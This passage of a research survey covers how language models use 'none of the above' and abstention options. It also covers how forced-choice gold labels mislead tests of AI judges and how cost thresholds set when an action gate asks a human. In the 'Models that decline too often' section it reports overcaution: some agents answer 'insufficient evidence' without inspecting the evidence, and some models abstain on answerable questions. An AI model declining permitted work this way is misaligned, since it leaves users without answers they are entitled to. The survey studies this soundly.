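| Jev, ordinary menu, with the result of the sum supplied | 100% | 100% |
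| Jev, a separate yes/no question about each candidate | 97% | 99% |
| Jev, a separate choice between "true" and "false" for each candidate | 61% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, which writes out its reasoning, ordinary menu | 100% | 100% |

(For the separate questions, a case counts as correct only if Jev judged all three candidates correctly.)

Jev can use "None" correctly when it is given the result. It can also recognize that 639 is wrong, since it rejected all three candidates in nearly every case when asked yes/no questions. The reasoning model's results show that the menus themselves don't prevent rejection. Jev fails when it has to both calculate the result and answer through a choice question.

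The wording and position of the rejection option made little difference. Jev rejected 9% of the menus when Zhong and colleagues renamed the option "Other", and 6% when they renamed it "None of the above". Moving the option to another place on the list corrected at most five of 40 failed cases about stock levels.

The amount of calculation mattered much more. Jev rejected 66% of the menus without a correct answer when the problem took one addition or subtraction, and 4% when it took two. Jev also rejected more of these menus when the wrong candidates were further from the true answer. In inventory problems, it rejected 20% of menus whose candidates were off by 1 to 5, and 88% of those whose candidates were off by 195 to 200.

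On many other tasks, Jev reliably rejected lists that lacked the correct answer. It made no mistakes in 64 problems about a refund policy or 64 about logical eligibility, whether or not the correct answer was listed. In smaller tests of 20 problems each, it also handled scheduling, chains of rules and overlaps between sets perfectly. It did much worse without the correct answer when calculating purchase totals (24% correct, against 94% with the answer listed) and when rounding up to find how many containers a load needs (2 of 20, against 18 of 20). A company could therefore test its "None" option on refund rules, find that it works, and then have it fail when the same system matches a $100 payment to a list of invoices.

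Jev's probabilities made a simple fix possible. "None" usually received more probability when the correct answer was missing, but rarely enough to make it the top choice. Zhong and colleagues used 20 separate problems to find the best threshold, 3%, and the program rejected the menu whenever "None" received at least that much probability. On the 100 test problems, this raised correct rejections from 7% to 79%, while correct choices fell only from 99% to 97%. For purchase totals, rejections rose from 24% to 79%, but correct choices fell further, from 94% to 86%. Calculations with times needed a different threshold, 13%. The right threshold can't be guessed from the model's documentation, so an operator using this fix needs labelled examples of misfit cases from each task.

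### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

A list can offer two residual labels: "none of the above", which means that no listed option is right, and "I don't know", which means that the answerer doesn't know which answer is right. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that, in several open models, detecting doubt about an answer and detecting the absence of any answer require different signals.

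In MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, "none of the above" is the correct answer to 115 questions and "I don't know or cannot answer" to 162. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave the set to Jev and to GPT-6 Sol, a general language model that reasons before it answers. Jev chose "none of the above" for 53.9% of the questions where it was correct, and GPT-6 Sol for 73.9%. Both models chose "I don't know" much less often when it was correct, Jev for 10.5% of those questions and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6%. Jev chose "I don't know" 18 times in total and was right 17 times.

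A hundred of the questions concern an organ that does not exist. Jev gave a substantive medical answer to 52 of them, chose "none of the above" for 38, and chose "I don't know" for 10. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho count only the "I don't know" answers as recognizing that the question can't be answered. In a working system, "none of the above" would also have kept the program from acting on a fictional organ, so 52% is a fairer wrong-pick rate than 90%, though still a poor one.

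Neither model was warned that some questions might be unanswerable. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho mention an older result in which GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the unanswerable questions under an ordinary prompt and for 44.4% to 51.8% when the prompt included such a warning. A sentence in the prompt can therefore make a large difference, although these figures don't show how many answerable questions the model declined after being warned.

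A second medical study distinguishes not knowing an answer from failing to notice that it is missing. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 2,382 clinical questions, which the models answered without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above" and changed nothing else, accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. On questions that a model had answered correctly in the original version, the newer of two Jev versions chose "none of the above" 71.0% of the time, Qwen3.6-27B 73.7%, and Baichuan-M3, a much larger medical model, 54.8%. These three models therefore overlooked the absence of an answer they had previously picked in about 26% to 45% of cases.

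Du and colleagues also added an "ABSTAIN" option while keeping the correct answer on the list. Jev used it for about 4.5% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was at most half a percentage point higher than its original accuracy on the full set. This gain came from dropping harder questions. Jev had been slightly more accurate on the remaining questions before the option was added.

Jev also rarely passed a question on when given the option. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) let it hand any of 738 questions to a stronger model when the answer could not be determined reliably. It did so for 1.6% of them, which covered only 3 of its 40 errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev graded answers and conversations against written criteria and chose "not applicable" in 28 of 3,414 judgments. As with the sums, though, the returned probabilities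 contained information that was usually missing from the chosen label. In a sample of 25 dialogues from that study, the probability of "not applicable" rose with the number of human raters who had given that answer.

### Models that decline too often

In 2025 the main complaint about language models was that they answered questions they should have declined. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as questions with a false premise or a missing fact. The 20 models they tested replied in free text, and another model judged whether each reply abstained. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Additional training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and reduced it even in mathematics and science. Needless abstention was uncommon, so Kirichenko and colleagues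 concentrated on cases where models should have abstained but answered.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now several generations old. Some of their successors decline to answer very often. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions based on findings in Arctic research papers. Each question had four substantive options and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version of each question, they replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one. Every model ran at high reasoning effort and answered each version three times.

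| Model | Abstained, answer on the list | Abstained, answer missing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 points |
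| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 points |

The models differ widely in how often they abstain, but removing the correct answer barely changed any model's rate. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Wilcox and colleagues found a statistically significant change only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash's abstention rate rose by only 3.9 points in this test, compared with 58 points in the legal test when the holding was missing.

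The difficulty of the Arctic questions probably explains much of this gap. The legal passages contain evidence about the right holding, but the Arctic questions ask for a specific finding without supplying the paper. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra answered every question in the first version, and its published scores imply that it was right only about half the time. A model that can't identify the correct finding can't detect that it is missing from the list. The scores also imply that when the correct option was listed, ChatGPT Astra was right on about nine in ten of the questions it answered. Many of its "false" abstentions may therefore have been reasonable responses to uncertainty, which the label "I abstain from answering" also covers. No expert in Arctic science reviewed the questions, so some of the answer key may also be wrong.

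In other settings the caution is excessive. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents on questions about changes in land use, which they could investigate with satellite images and software tools. Every answer field accepted "insufficient evidence". Ten models gave that answer in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was correct, so most did well on the real misfit cases. But GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra also gave it in 30% to 43% of runs on questions that asked what an image showed, usually after two or three tool calls and without looking at any image. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered some of the questions that these models declined every time.

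Classification can go wrong in the same direction. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. The instructions told the models to answer "Other" if the topic was unclear, "Neutral" if the sentiment was unclear, and "No" if they could not tell whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. "No" could therefore mean either that a comment was not hateful or sarcastic, or that the model could not tell.

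People labelled 500 of the comments under the same instructions. They used "Other" 291 times, compared with 427 for ChatGPT, 390 for Gemini and 441 for Grok. They marked 46 comments as hateful, while those three models each marked 9 to 11. On average, all four models missed 79.9% of the hateful comments and 75.0% of the sarcastic ones.

Claude, by contrast, used "Other" only 169 times, and it labelled 231 comments as negative where people labelled 90. People and Claude followed the same instructions without relying on "Other" as heavily, so the instructions alone don't determine the outcome. The study also shows a limit of checking one model against another. The models agreed that most comments were not sarcastic, but they agreed on which ones were sarcastic no more than chance would produce. A system that accepts an answer whenever two models agree would have approved the wrong label for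 most of the sarcastic comments the models missed.

### What explains the choices

One explanation is that training and testing reward guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students facing a hard exam. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess that is probably wrong scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers who select models by such scores will therefore favour the ones that guess.

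Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive versions of one model, Tülu 3, and found evidence for this: reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made the model less likely to abstain. The argument applies less directly to the legal and arithmetic tests, where "none" earns full marks when it is correct. It applies there only if a model has learned from thousands of earlier questions to assume that one of the substantive options is always right. A general habit of guessing also can't explain why Jev rejected every bad menu about refunds and almost none about sums. The habit may affect how often a model guesses overall, but something in the task must explain that difference.

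A choice question may also lead the model to compare the options with one another and return the best one, even if it is wrong. This fits with renormalization, which makes the probabilities add up to one, and with Rajput and colleagues' finding that Jev's score for an option depends on the others. The success of the yes/no questions in the arithmetic test also supports this explanation. However, when Zhong and colleagues' "true" or "false" questions presented one candidate at a time, Jev still judged all three correctly in only 27% of cases with no right answer. It therefore accepts wrong numbers even without others to compare them with. Jev's "true" scores ranked correct candidates above wrong ones almost perfectly, but near misses often scored above 0.5. Zhong and colleagues could not look inside the model to find out why two question types with the same meaning give such different results.

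The controls best support the computation a case requires as the explanation, at least for Jev. Giving Jev the result of the calculation raised its correct rejections from 7% to 100%, with the menu unchanged. Picking the closest of three numbers requires only a rough estimate of the sum, while rejecting 642 when the answer is 641 requires the exact value. That would explain why Jev was good at picking the closest number but bad at rejecting wrong ones, and why it improved when the wrong numbers were far from the answer. Yang and colleagues found a related limit in questions from other fields. Jev answered 97.5% of those that a larger language model could solve without writing anything down, but only 74% of the others.

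Difficulty with calculation can't be the whole explanation, because Jev answered yes/no questions about the same sums with 99% accuracy, also without writing out intermediate steps. The errors seem to come from combining the calculation with the choice format. Yes/no answers also become less reliable as the sums get longer, but they remain far better than the menu at rejecting wrong answers. With five operations, Jev judged all three candidates correctly in 66% of the cases with no right answer, while on the ordinary menu it chose "None" in only 2%.

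Written reasoning helps when the model has the facts it needs to reject every option, as Qwen3.5-9B did. It did not make the models in the Arctic test sensitive to a missing answer, and in AbstentionBench it often made results worse. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution and still give an answer, so more computation would not be enough to stop such a model from answering.

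How cautious a model is overall seems to depend largely on its training. Demir trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 legal items, in one run to match Jev's probabilities and in another to give the correct labels:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate | Extra "none" answers when the holding was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 21.8% | 58.1% | 20.1 points |
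| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 31.2% | 24.6% | 44.2 points |
| Trained on correct labels | 38.1% | 7.2% | 54.7 points |

The version trained on Jev's probabilities matched Jev's caution almost exactly. The version trained on correct labels picked a wrong holding more often than either of the others, but it was also the best at telling the two kinds of item apart. Since all three started from the same model, this is good evidence that training can change both how cautious a model is and how well it applies that caution to the right items. But the test items were the same kind as the training items, so the result doesn't show that the skill carries over to other kinds of misfit cases.

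Developers already train models to be cautious. The training data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, includes questions that the model should answer with a marker for "I don't know", for instance because the answer depends on an unstated date. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained with a stated reward for admitting ignorance, which the prompt can raise or lower. Differences between releases also suggest that caution changes with training. On *EarthRecord*'s recognition questions that need a map, GPT-6 Sol answered "insufficient evidence" in 8.1% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 46.3%. Operators may therefore have to measure both error rates again when they move to a new version.

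Prompts can make models abstain more often without making them better at choosing when to abstain. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) added one example of an unanswerable question to the prompts of 13 models, which led to 272 new abstentions on answerable questions. Before the change, the models had answered those questions nearly as accurately as the ones they continued to answer, so the example did not detectably help them abstain where they would have been wrong.

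Yang and colleagues took a more selective approach to training models to hand questions over. They made "hand this to a stronger model" the target answer for questions that a model had got wrong after training on other data. The share of errors handed over by Kev-4B, an open model built to work like Jev, rose from 23% to 47%. But after the same training, the models handed over only 3% to 9% of errors with another cause, an out-of-date summary in the text they had to judge.

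## Test labels that were themselves forced choices

To calculate a wrong-pick rate, you have to know which cases have a correct label on the list. Researchers who create misfit cases by deleting the right answer from a test already know this. An operator who tests a gate or a content filter on real cases usually has to ask people. Several raters choose a label for each case, and the operator treats the majority choice or the average as the correct answer, called the gold label. The system's score is the share of cases in which it returns the gold label.

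If the raters have to use the same list as the system, a case that fits none of the labels still gets a gold label. Suppose three raters look at the proposal to delete the only copy of some old logs. All three would like to answer "allow once a copy has been made", but the form offers only "allow" and "block", and two of them choose "block". The gold label is then "block", and a gate that returns "block" is marked correct. A gate could score 100% on such a test without the operator learning that the list lacks a category.

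### Marking every label that could be right

Forced choices also hide cases that fit more than one label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied the effect on AI judges, which are models that rate the output of other AI systems for qualities such as toxicity or helpfulness. They use "rating indeterminacy" to describe criteria that allow several valid interpretations, so that a rater may find more than one rating reasonable. A tester can instead ask for a response set, in which the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply. If the question is whether a comment is toxic, a forced choice allows only "yes" or "no", while a response set also lets the rater mark both.

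In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan and colleagues model how a rater arrives at a single label. The rater has a stable response set, meaning the labels they would consistently accept after careful thought. Lapses of attention can change the set they report. If the form demands one label, they then pick one from that set. For each item,

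O = F(Eθ),

where θ is the share of raters with each stable response set, E contains the probabilities of error, and F contains the probability of picking each label from a given set. O is the share of raters who choose each label, and an ordinary test records nothing else. When there are more possible response sets than labels, infinitely many values of θ fit the same O. Hiring more raters doesn't solve this, because it only measures O more precisely.

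The lost information can reverse a decision. Suppose 30% of raters choose "toxic" for a comment and 70% choose "not toxic". Let β be the share of the second group who would also have accepted "toxic". The share of all raters who find "toxic" reasonable is then

0.30 + 0.70β.

If β is zero, the share of raters who find "toxic" reasonable is 30%. If β is 0.3, it is 51%. A filter that removes a comment when that share is at least half would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, although the forced choices are identical.

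In this example, every response set contains at least one label. This works for ambiguous cases, but a rater who must mark something can't report that nothing fits. A form meant to find misfit cases also has to let raters leave every label unmarked or choose "none of these".

### How two judges can swap rank

Suppose a company compares two AI judges on 100 actions proposed by agents. For 70 of the actions, only one of the labels "allow" and "block" is reasonable. For the other 30, the raters find both labels reasonable but pick "block" when they have to choose, because it feels safer.

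| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 70 clear cases | 60 | 68 |
| Chose "block" on the 30 ambiguous cases | 30 | 10 |
| Score against single labels | 90% | 78% |
| Score against response sets | 90% | 98% |

Judge A scores 12 points higher than judge B on single labels, although it makes ten clear mistakes and judge B makes two. Judge B loses because it is also marked wrong in 20 cases where it answered "allow" and the raters would have accepted that answer. Once the company counts any label in the response set as right, judge B leads by 8 points. Judge A's habit of blocking ambiguous actions is useful if the company wants its gate to block all of them, but the company should then give that rule to both judges and to the raters.

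Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as whether a summary is fluent or factually consistent with its source. They picked the best judge by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well it decided which outputs to suppress and estimated how many outputs have a certain property. Judges picked by their agreement with single labels did up to 31% worse than judges picked by their agreement with response sets.

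The models differed widely in how they handled ambiguity. When a judge had called a summary "not fluent" under forced choice, the estimated chance that its response set also included "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across models. On that task, one agreement measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo highest, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Guerdan and colleagues calculate that picking GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have added 28 percentage points to the estimate's error. On other tasks, such as one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the best score on the usual agreement measure also gave the most accurate estimate.

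The human half of this experiment is partly simulated because the datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values for β, based on what they had measured in the AI judges, and assumed that all raters pick from a given response set in the same way. The 31% is therefore the worst result under plausible assumptions, and nobody has yet shown that real raters' response sets would produce it. The models are also old now, though the equation above applies to any model.

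### Raters who could not answer "not applicable"

Real ratings have a related problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the study in which Jev rarely chose "not applicable", compared Jev and Perplexity's Decider with three fast, low-priced language models on 5,003 judgments from seven public benchmarks. The answers available to human raters differed between benchmarks.

The raters for HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot replies, could not abstain. Jev answered "not applicable" for the factual correctness of eight replies. One just says "You're welcome!", two answer a request for a list of wild superpowers, and three offer emotional support. Six of the eight have the top gold label, which means that the reply includes all pertinent facts and has no errors. "Not applicable" looks like the better answer for most of these replies. An exception is an outline for a blog post that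 names real breweries. The study left abstentions out of its accuracy figures, so these answers did not affect Jev's score.

Raters of FED, a set of conversations with chatbots, could answer "not applicable" to any question. They often did so when asked whether the system recovers from its own errors. In the 25 conversations sampled, 29 of the 125 ratings on this question were "not applicable", mostly with a note that the system had made no error. The researchers dropped these ratings before averaging the rest, so if four of five raters answer "not applicable" and the fifth answers "yes", the gold label is "yes".

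Jev abstained on 17 of these conversations, usually where at least one rater had done so too. It answered "no" for the remaining eight, and all eight counted as wrong because their gold labels were "somewhat" or "yes". The Decider also answered "no" whenever it did not abstain, and was wrong all seven times. This is probably because the surviving ratings came mainly from people who had noticed an error. If so, the gold label describes how well the system recovered if it made an error, a condition the criterion doesn't mention.

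On all seven benchmark panels with graded criteria, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the gold labels. On Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of these panels, the language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. Of the 72 confident errors from panels with several raters per item, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. Some of these errors may therefore be reasonable answers that were outvoted. But that can't explain the errors on items where the raters were unanimous, and models that learned from similar text may share the same mistakes.

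Agreement among models is a poor substitute for a sound gold label. According to Tang and Zheng, TypeSafe publishes no results for Jev on public benchmarks and instead compares Jev's answers with the average answer of two frontier models.

### Conventions that the label's name does not state

The largest gap in the rubric study was on essays by people learning English. Two trained raters had graded each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. Jev matched the gold label only 13.4% of the time, while the two raters matched each other 51.4% of the time. But when the researchers raised every one of Jev's grades by one level, it matched 50.4% of the time. Jev had ranked the essays in roughly the right order but graded nearly all of them too low. The raters may have been grading by the standard of other learners, a standard missing from the criteria Jev was given.

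Part of the gap came from rounding. The two grades averaged to a half level in 46.8% of cases, and the researchers rounded these up. Rounding them down would have raised Jev's score to 29.1% without changing any answers. The Decider's result counts against the idea of an unstated standard, since it read the same criteria and matched the labels up to 51.0% of the time. The study does not explain that result.

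Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, looked for unstated conventions across many more tasks. They took 24 papers from language-processing conferences between 2024 and 2026 and replaced each paper's method with Jev, keeping the paper's test data and scoring rule. They wrote the questions from the papers' own instructions and label definitions and gave Jev no labelled examples. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, counting a score up to half a point lower as a match.

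For each of the other 34, Šuppa and Kopčan assigned one main cause:

| Main cause of the shortfall | Test sets |
|---|---|
| An annotation convention that the label's name does not state | 18 |
| A very large list of labels | 4 |
| Probabilities too coarse for the paper's method | 1 |
| Other or unclear | 11 |

One of the 18 is a collection of hateful posts whose labels include "Incitement to Violence". The annotators also used this label for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, compared with 150 in the gold labels. It's unclear from the labels alone why the annotators did this. They may have regarded such praise as a form of incitement, or the list may have had no better label for it. If there was no better label, the posts are misfit cases, and a model that reproduces the gold labels perfectly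 has learned to misfile them as the annotators did.

Models can learn unwritten rules of this kind from examples. In 38 of the 46 test sets, the original method had been trained on the paper's own labels. Jev matched it on only four of those 38, but on all eight of the others. On a smaller group of tasks, fine-tuning an open model with 500 labelled examples closed a median 97% of the gap between Jev and the original method. These results fit the explanation, although trained methods would also do better on tasks that are hard for other reasons.

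More direct evidence is weaker. A language model drafted the causes and one of the researchers checked them, with only moderate to good agreement (kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Assigning a single main cause to each test set is also a forced choice, and about a third of the cases ended up under a residual label. Šuppa and Kopčan also collected 65 sentences stating a convention and added them to Jev's questions. Scores rose by 2.5 points on average, compared with 14.4 points for fully rewritten questions. Stating a convention therefore helps, but the written conventions account for a small part of the shortfall.

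### When single labels are good enough

Single labels are practical because each rater gives one answer per case and teams can compare their accuracy in one table. Guerdan and colleagues accept that response sets may require more thought from raters and so cost more. With response sets, the operator must also decide how many raters have to find a label reasonable before the system acts on it.

The simpler method is good enough if each case has exactly one right answer and the list contains it. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, used a task of this kind, in which a judge decides whether the response to a reasoning question agrees with a reference answer. At least two people labelled each item, and a third settled any disagreement. The task isn't trivial, because two formulas can look different and still be equal, and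 a standard rule-based program gets only 67% of the easier items right. But if two annotators disagree, one of them is wrong, and the third can correct the mistake. With the uncopied logs, both labels were wrong, so a third annotator could only pick one of them.

Asking a model the same question many times does not replace having more raters. Zhang and Martinez collected ten answers per item from each of seven models. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, a model's ten answers to an item contained only as much information as one or two independent ratings.

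An operator can often make single labels sufficient by writing better rules. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a clearly defined "maybe" for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. A case where neither is reasonable needs its own label. Single labels also suffice if the operator wants to continue an old series of decisions, including its unwritten conventions, because the test should then measure agreement with past practice.

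For other tasks, the extra rating work can be modest. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was enough to pick judges almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. Those 100 items would be less useful for finding a rare missing category, even if raters could leave the form blank. If one case in a thousand fits no label, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing one.

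## When to decline: error costs and cases of an unknown kind

A gate that can return "ask human" needs a rule for when to do so. If it rarely asks, harmful actions get through, and if it asks about everything, a person does the work it was meant to save. The standard approach assigns a loss to each kind of mistake and picks the answer with the lowest expected loss.

### Thresholds from the cost of errors

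Suppose that allowing an unsafe action costs 100, blocking a safe one costs 5, and asking a person costs 2. Correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that the action is safe, the expected costs are:

- allow: 100 × (1 − p)
- block: 5 × p
- ask: 2

Allowing costs less than asking when 100(1 − p) < 2, which means p > 0.98. Blocking costs less than asking when 5p < 2, which means p < 0.40. The gate should therefore allow an action when p is above 0.98, block it when p is below 0.40, and ask a person in between.

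For example, if the probability that an action is safe is 0.90, allowing it would cost 10 on average and blocking it 4.50, so asking a person at a cost of 2 is better than either. If there were no one to ask, the gate should switch from blocking to allowing at a probability of 100/105, or about 0.95, where either choice costs about 4.76 on average. Asking would never be worthwhile if it cost more than that.

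This is Chow's rule, named after C. Chow, who published a paper in 1970 on recognition systems that may reject an input. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, gives a version for gates where every wrong automatic action costs the same. The gate acts alone when its top probability exceeds

1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong action).

The threshold of 0.80 in CodeReport Global's sample program is therefore right if a wrong action costs five times as much as a review. With the costs above, allowing an action at 0.80 would cost 20 on average, ten times as much as asking for a review.

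An operator is better off applying the rule in code than putting the costs in the prompt and relying on the model to account for them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested the prompt approach by stating a penalty for wrong answers and letting language models abstain. Raising the penalty had a negligible effect on what they did.

### Whether the probabilities fit the rule

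Chow's rule assumes calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 98% of the actions a model rates 98% likely to be safe must be safe. Calibration describes groups of decisions, so it can hold even if one action rated 98% likely to be safe is plainly dangerous.

Jev often meets the condition. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested it on 37 datasets and found its choice probabilities well calibrated on short, well-defined decisions but overconfident when it chose actions step by step in games. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found a similar difference within one medical specialty, where Jev's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on exam questions but too high on 52 diagnostic cases.

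Models also differ in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), which tested decisions inside agents, Clef had a mean confidence of 0.66 and was right 76% of the time. Probabilities read from Gemma, a general model, averaged 0.98, but it was right only 79% of the time. A threshold of 0.98 would therefore let Gemma act alone on many cases it gets wrong and make Clef decline many it gets right.

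Some interfaces also return a "confidence" that isn't a probability. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, examined five open decision models and found that this field measures how concentrated the probabilities are. In one example, a model gave a patient's case a 0.896 probability of needing immediate care and reported a confidence of 0.632. Brom lists the formulas, which for two options turn a probability of 0.98 into a confidence of 0.96 in Jev's version and about 0.86 in the version used by Laya, an open model. A developer who compares the confidence, instead of the probability, with a threshold of 0.98 will send far too many cases to a person.

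Rounding causes a further problem at high stakes. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and in Brom's test it gave one option exactly 1.00 in about three quarters of its answers. If the error cost of a wrong "allow" were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.998, but Jev would return 1.00 for both 0.996, which is below the threshold, and 0.9999, which is above it.

### When neither label is right

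Even well-calibrated probabilities fail if the list lacks a category. The gate's *p* is the probability of "safe" on the assumption that one of the two labels applies. Let *u* be the probability that neither does. If allowing such a case is also wrong, the probability that "allow" is right is

(1 − u) × p.

Suppose the gate reports a probability of 0.99 for "allow", but 5% of the cases with that value fit neither label. The probability that "allow" is right is then 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. The expected cost of allowing rises from 1 to about 6, so the gate should ask, even though 0.99 is above the threshold.

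Once *u* reaches 2%, no reported value of *p* is high enough to justify allowing, because allowing has a lower expected loss than asking only if (1 − *u*)*p* is above 0.98. If refusing a misfit case carries the same loss of 5 as refusing a safe action, blocking is also justified less often. The threshold for blocking falls from 0.40 to about 0.37 at *u* = 5%, and once *u* reaches 40%, the gate should always ask.

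The relevant share of misfit cases is their share among cases with the same reported probability. Misfit cases may make up only 0.1% of all traffic but a much larger share of one kind of action, such as deletions on a full disk.

If reviewers marked misfit cases as errors, an operator checking past decisions would find that the gate's answers at 0.99 were right only about 94% of the time, and could correct the number to 0.94. But reviewers limited to the same two labels will often agree with the gate. Corrections based on past decisions also don't cover new kinds of cases.

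Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, argues that a similar loss occurs inside Jev. The test used 365 questions about propositions whose exact probability followed from the facts supplied. Jev's yes/no answers differed from the true probability by 0.08 on average, and its choices between "True" and "False" by 0.24. Porcedda explains the difference by supposing that Jev gives some probability to a third value, "uncertain", then drops it and scales up the other two.

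In Porcedda's example, a wrong decision costs 100 and passing the case on costs 45. Jev returns 0.632 for "True", so acting on that answer has an expected cost of 36.8 and looks like the best choice. The fitted model splits the same answer into 0.400 true, 0.367 uncertain and 0.233 false. With that much uncertainty, the best choice is to pass the case on.

The evidence for a hidden third value is indirect. Porcedda fitted a curve with a few adjustable parameters to Jev's answers, and other distortions could produce a similar curve. The corrected answers are intervals averaging 0.29 wide, so they can more easily contain the true value. The uncertainty is about whether a proposition is true or false, so restoring that uncertainty would not show that a list lacks a category.

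### Doubt among the labels and doubt about the list

The top probability reflects doubt about which listed label fits best, but not doubt about whether any of them fits. It can be 0.99 for a case that fits no label but resembles a safe action more than an unsafe one. Changing the threshold therefore helps with close calls but may do nothing for cases that fit no label.

Missing information creates a similar difficulty, though some models do become less confident in response. *SanSi* (2026) describes a decision model that runs its input through the same layers repeatedly. The researchers removed the key evidence from 382 items, so that the right response was to spread the probability evenly over the options. The model still gave a firm answer to 27.1% of them after one pass and to 17.5% after eight. The extra passes were less useful for ordinary mistakes because they raised the model's mean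 confidence on wrong answers from 0.567 to 0.660, about as much as on right ones.

According to Brom, an audit of a decision model by Shankaranarayana and colleagues found that good calibration on familiar tasks does not reveal missing knowledge. An operator who tests a gate on routine actions may find that its probabilities are accurate, but this result may not carry over to an action whose backup status is missing from the input.

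Misleading information can be worse than missing information. Yang and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, using the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance. On synthetic logs, 11 models scored between 0.68 and 0.93 for their own errors. When the input contained an out-of-date summary, scores fell to between 0.18 and 0.66, and seven models scored below chance, meaning their wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than their right ones. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports the same reversal when label names pulled answers away from the labels' definitions. In these cases, a confidence threshold tends to send the right answers to a person and accept the wrong ones.

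### Detecting that no label applies

The most direct method is to add a "none of these" option and train the model to use it. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that a single organization trains for its own decisions, such as which unit of a public legal office should handle a message from a court. In about half of the training questions that offered the option, the request marked it as the way to abstain (declared). In the rest, the model had to recognize it from its description alone (undeclared). The results for the two versions were similar, so a caller does not need to mark the option.

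Antunes and colleagues also gave each option an adequacy score, which rates how well that option fits without reference to the others. If the highest score is low, the model can abstain even though one option beats the rest. They compared the two signals on 627 synthetic questions, of which 146 had no right answer except "none of these":

| Signal, with a threshold of 0.5 | Misfit questions detected | False-abstention rate | Area under the curve |
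|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "none of these" | 25% | 2.5% | 0.79 |
| Highest adequacy score among the other options | 66% | 29% | 0.76 |

The adequacy score detected about 60 more misfit questions but also raised about 127 more false alarms. With the costs used above (100 for each mistake and 2 for each question to a person), this would be worthwhile if the missed cases would otherwise be allowed. However, the areas under the curve are almost equal, so much of the difference comes from applying the same threshold to two scores with different scales. A lower threshold on "none of these" would also detect more misfit cases, just as a 3% threshold raised Jev's correct rejections of arithmetic menus from 7% to 79%.

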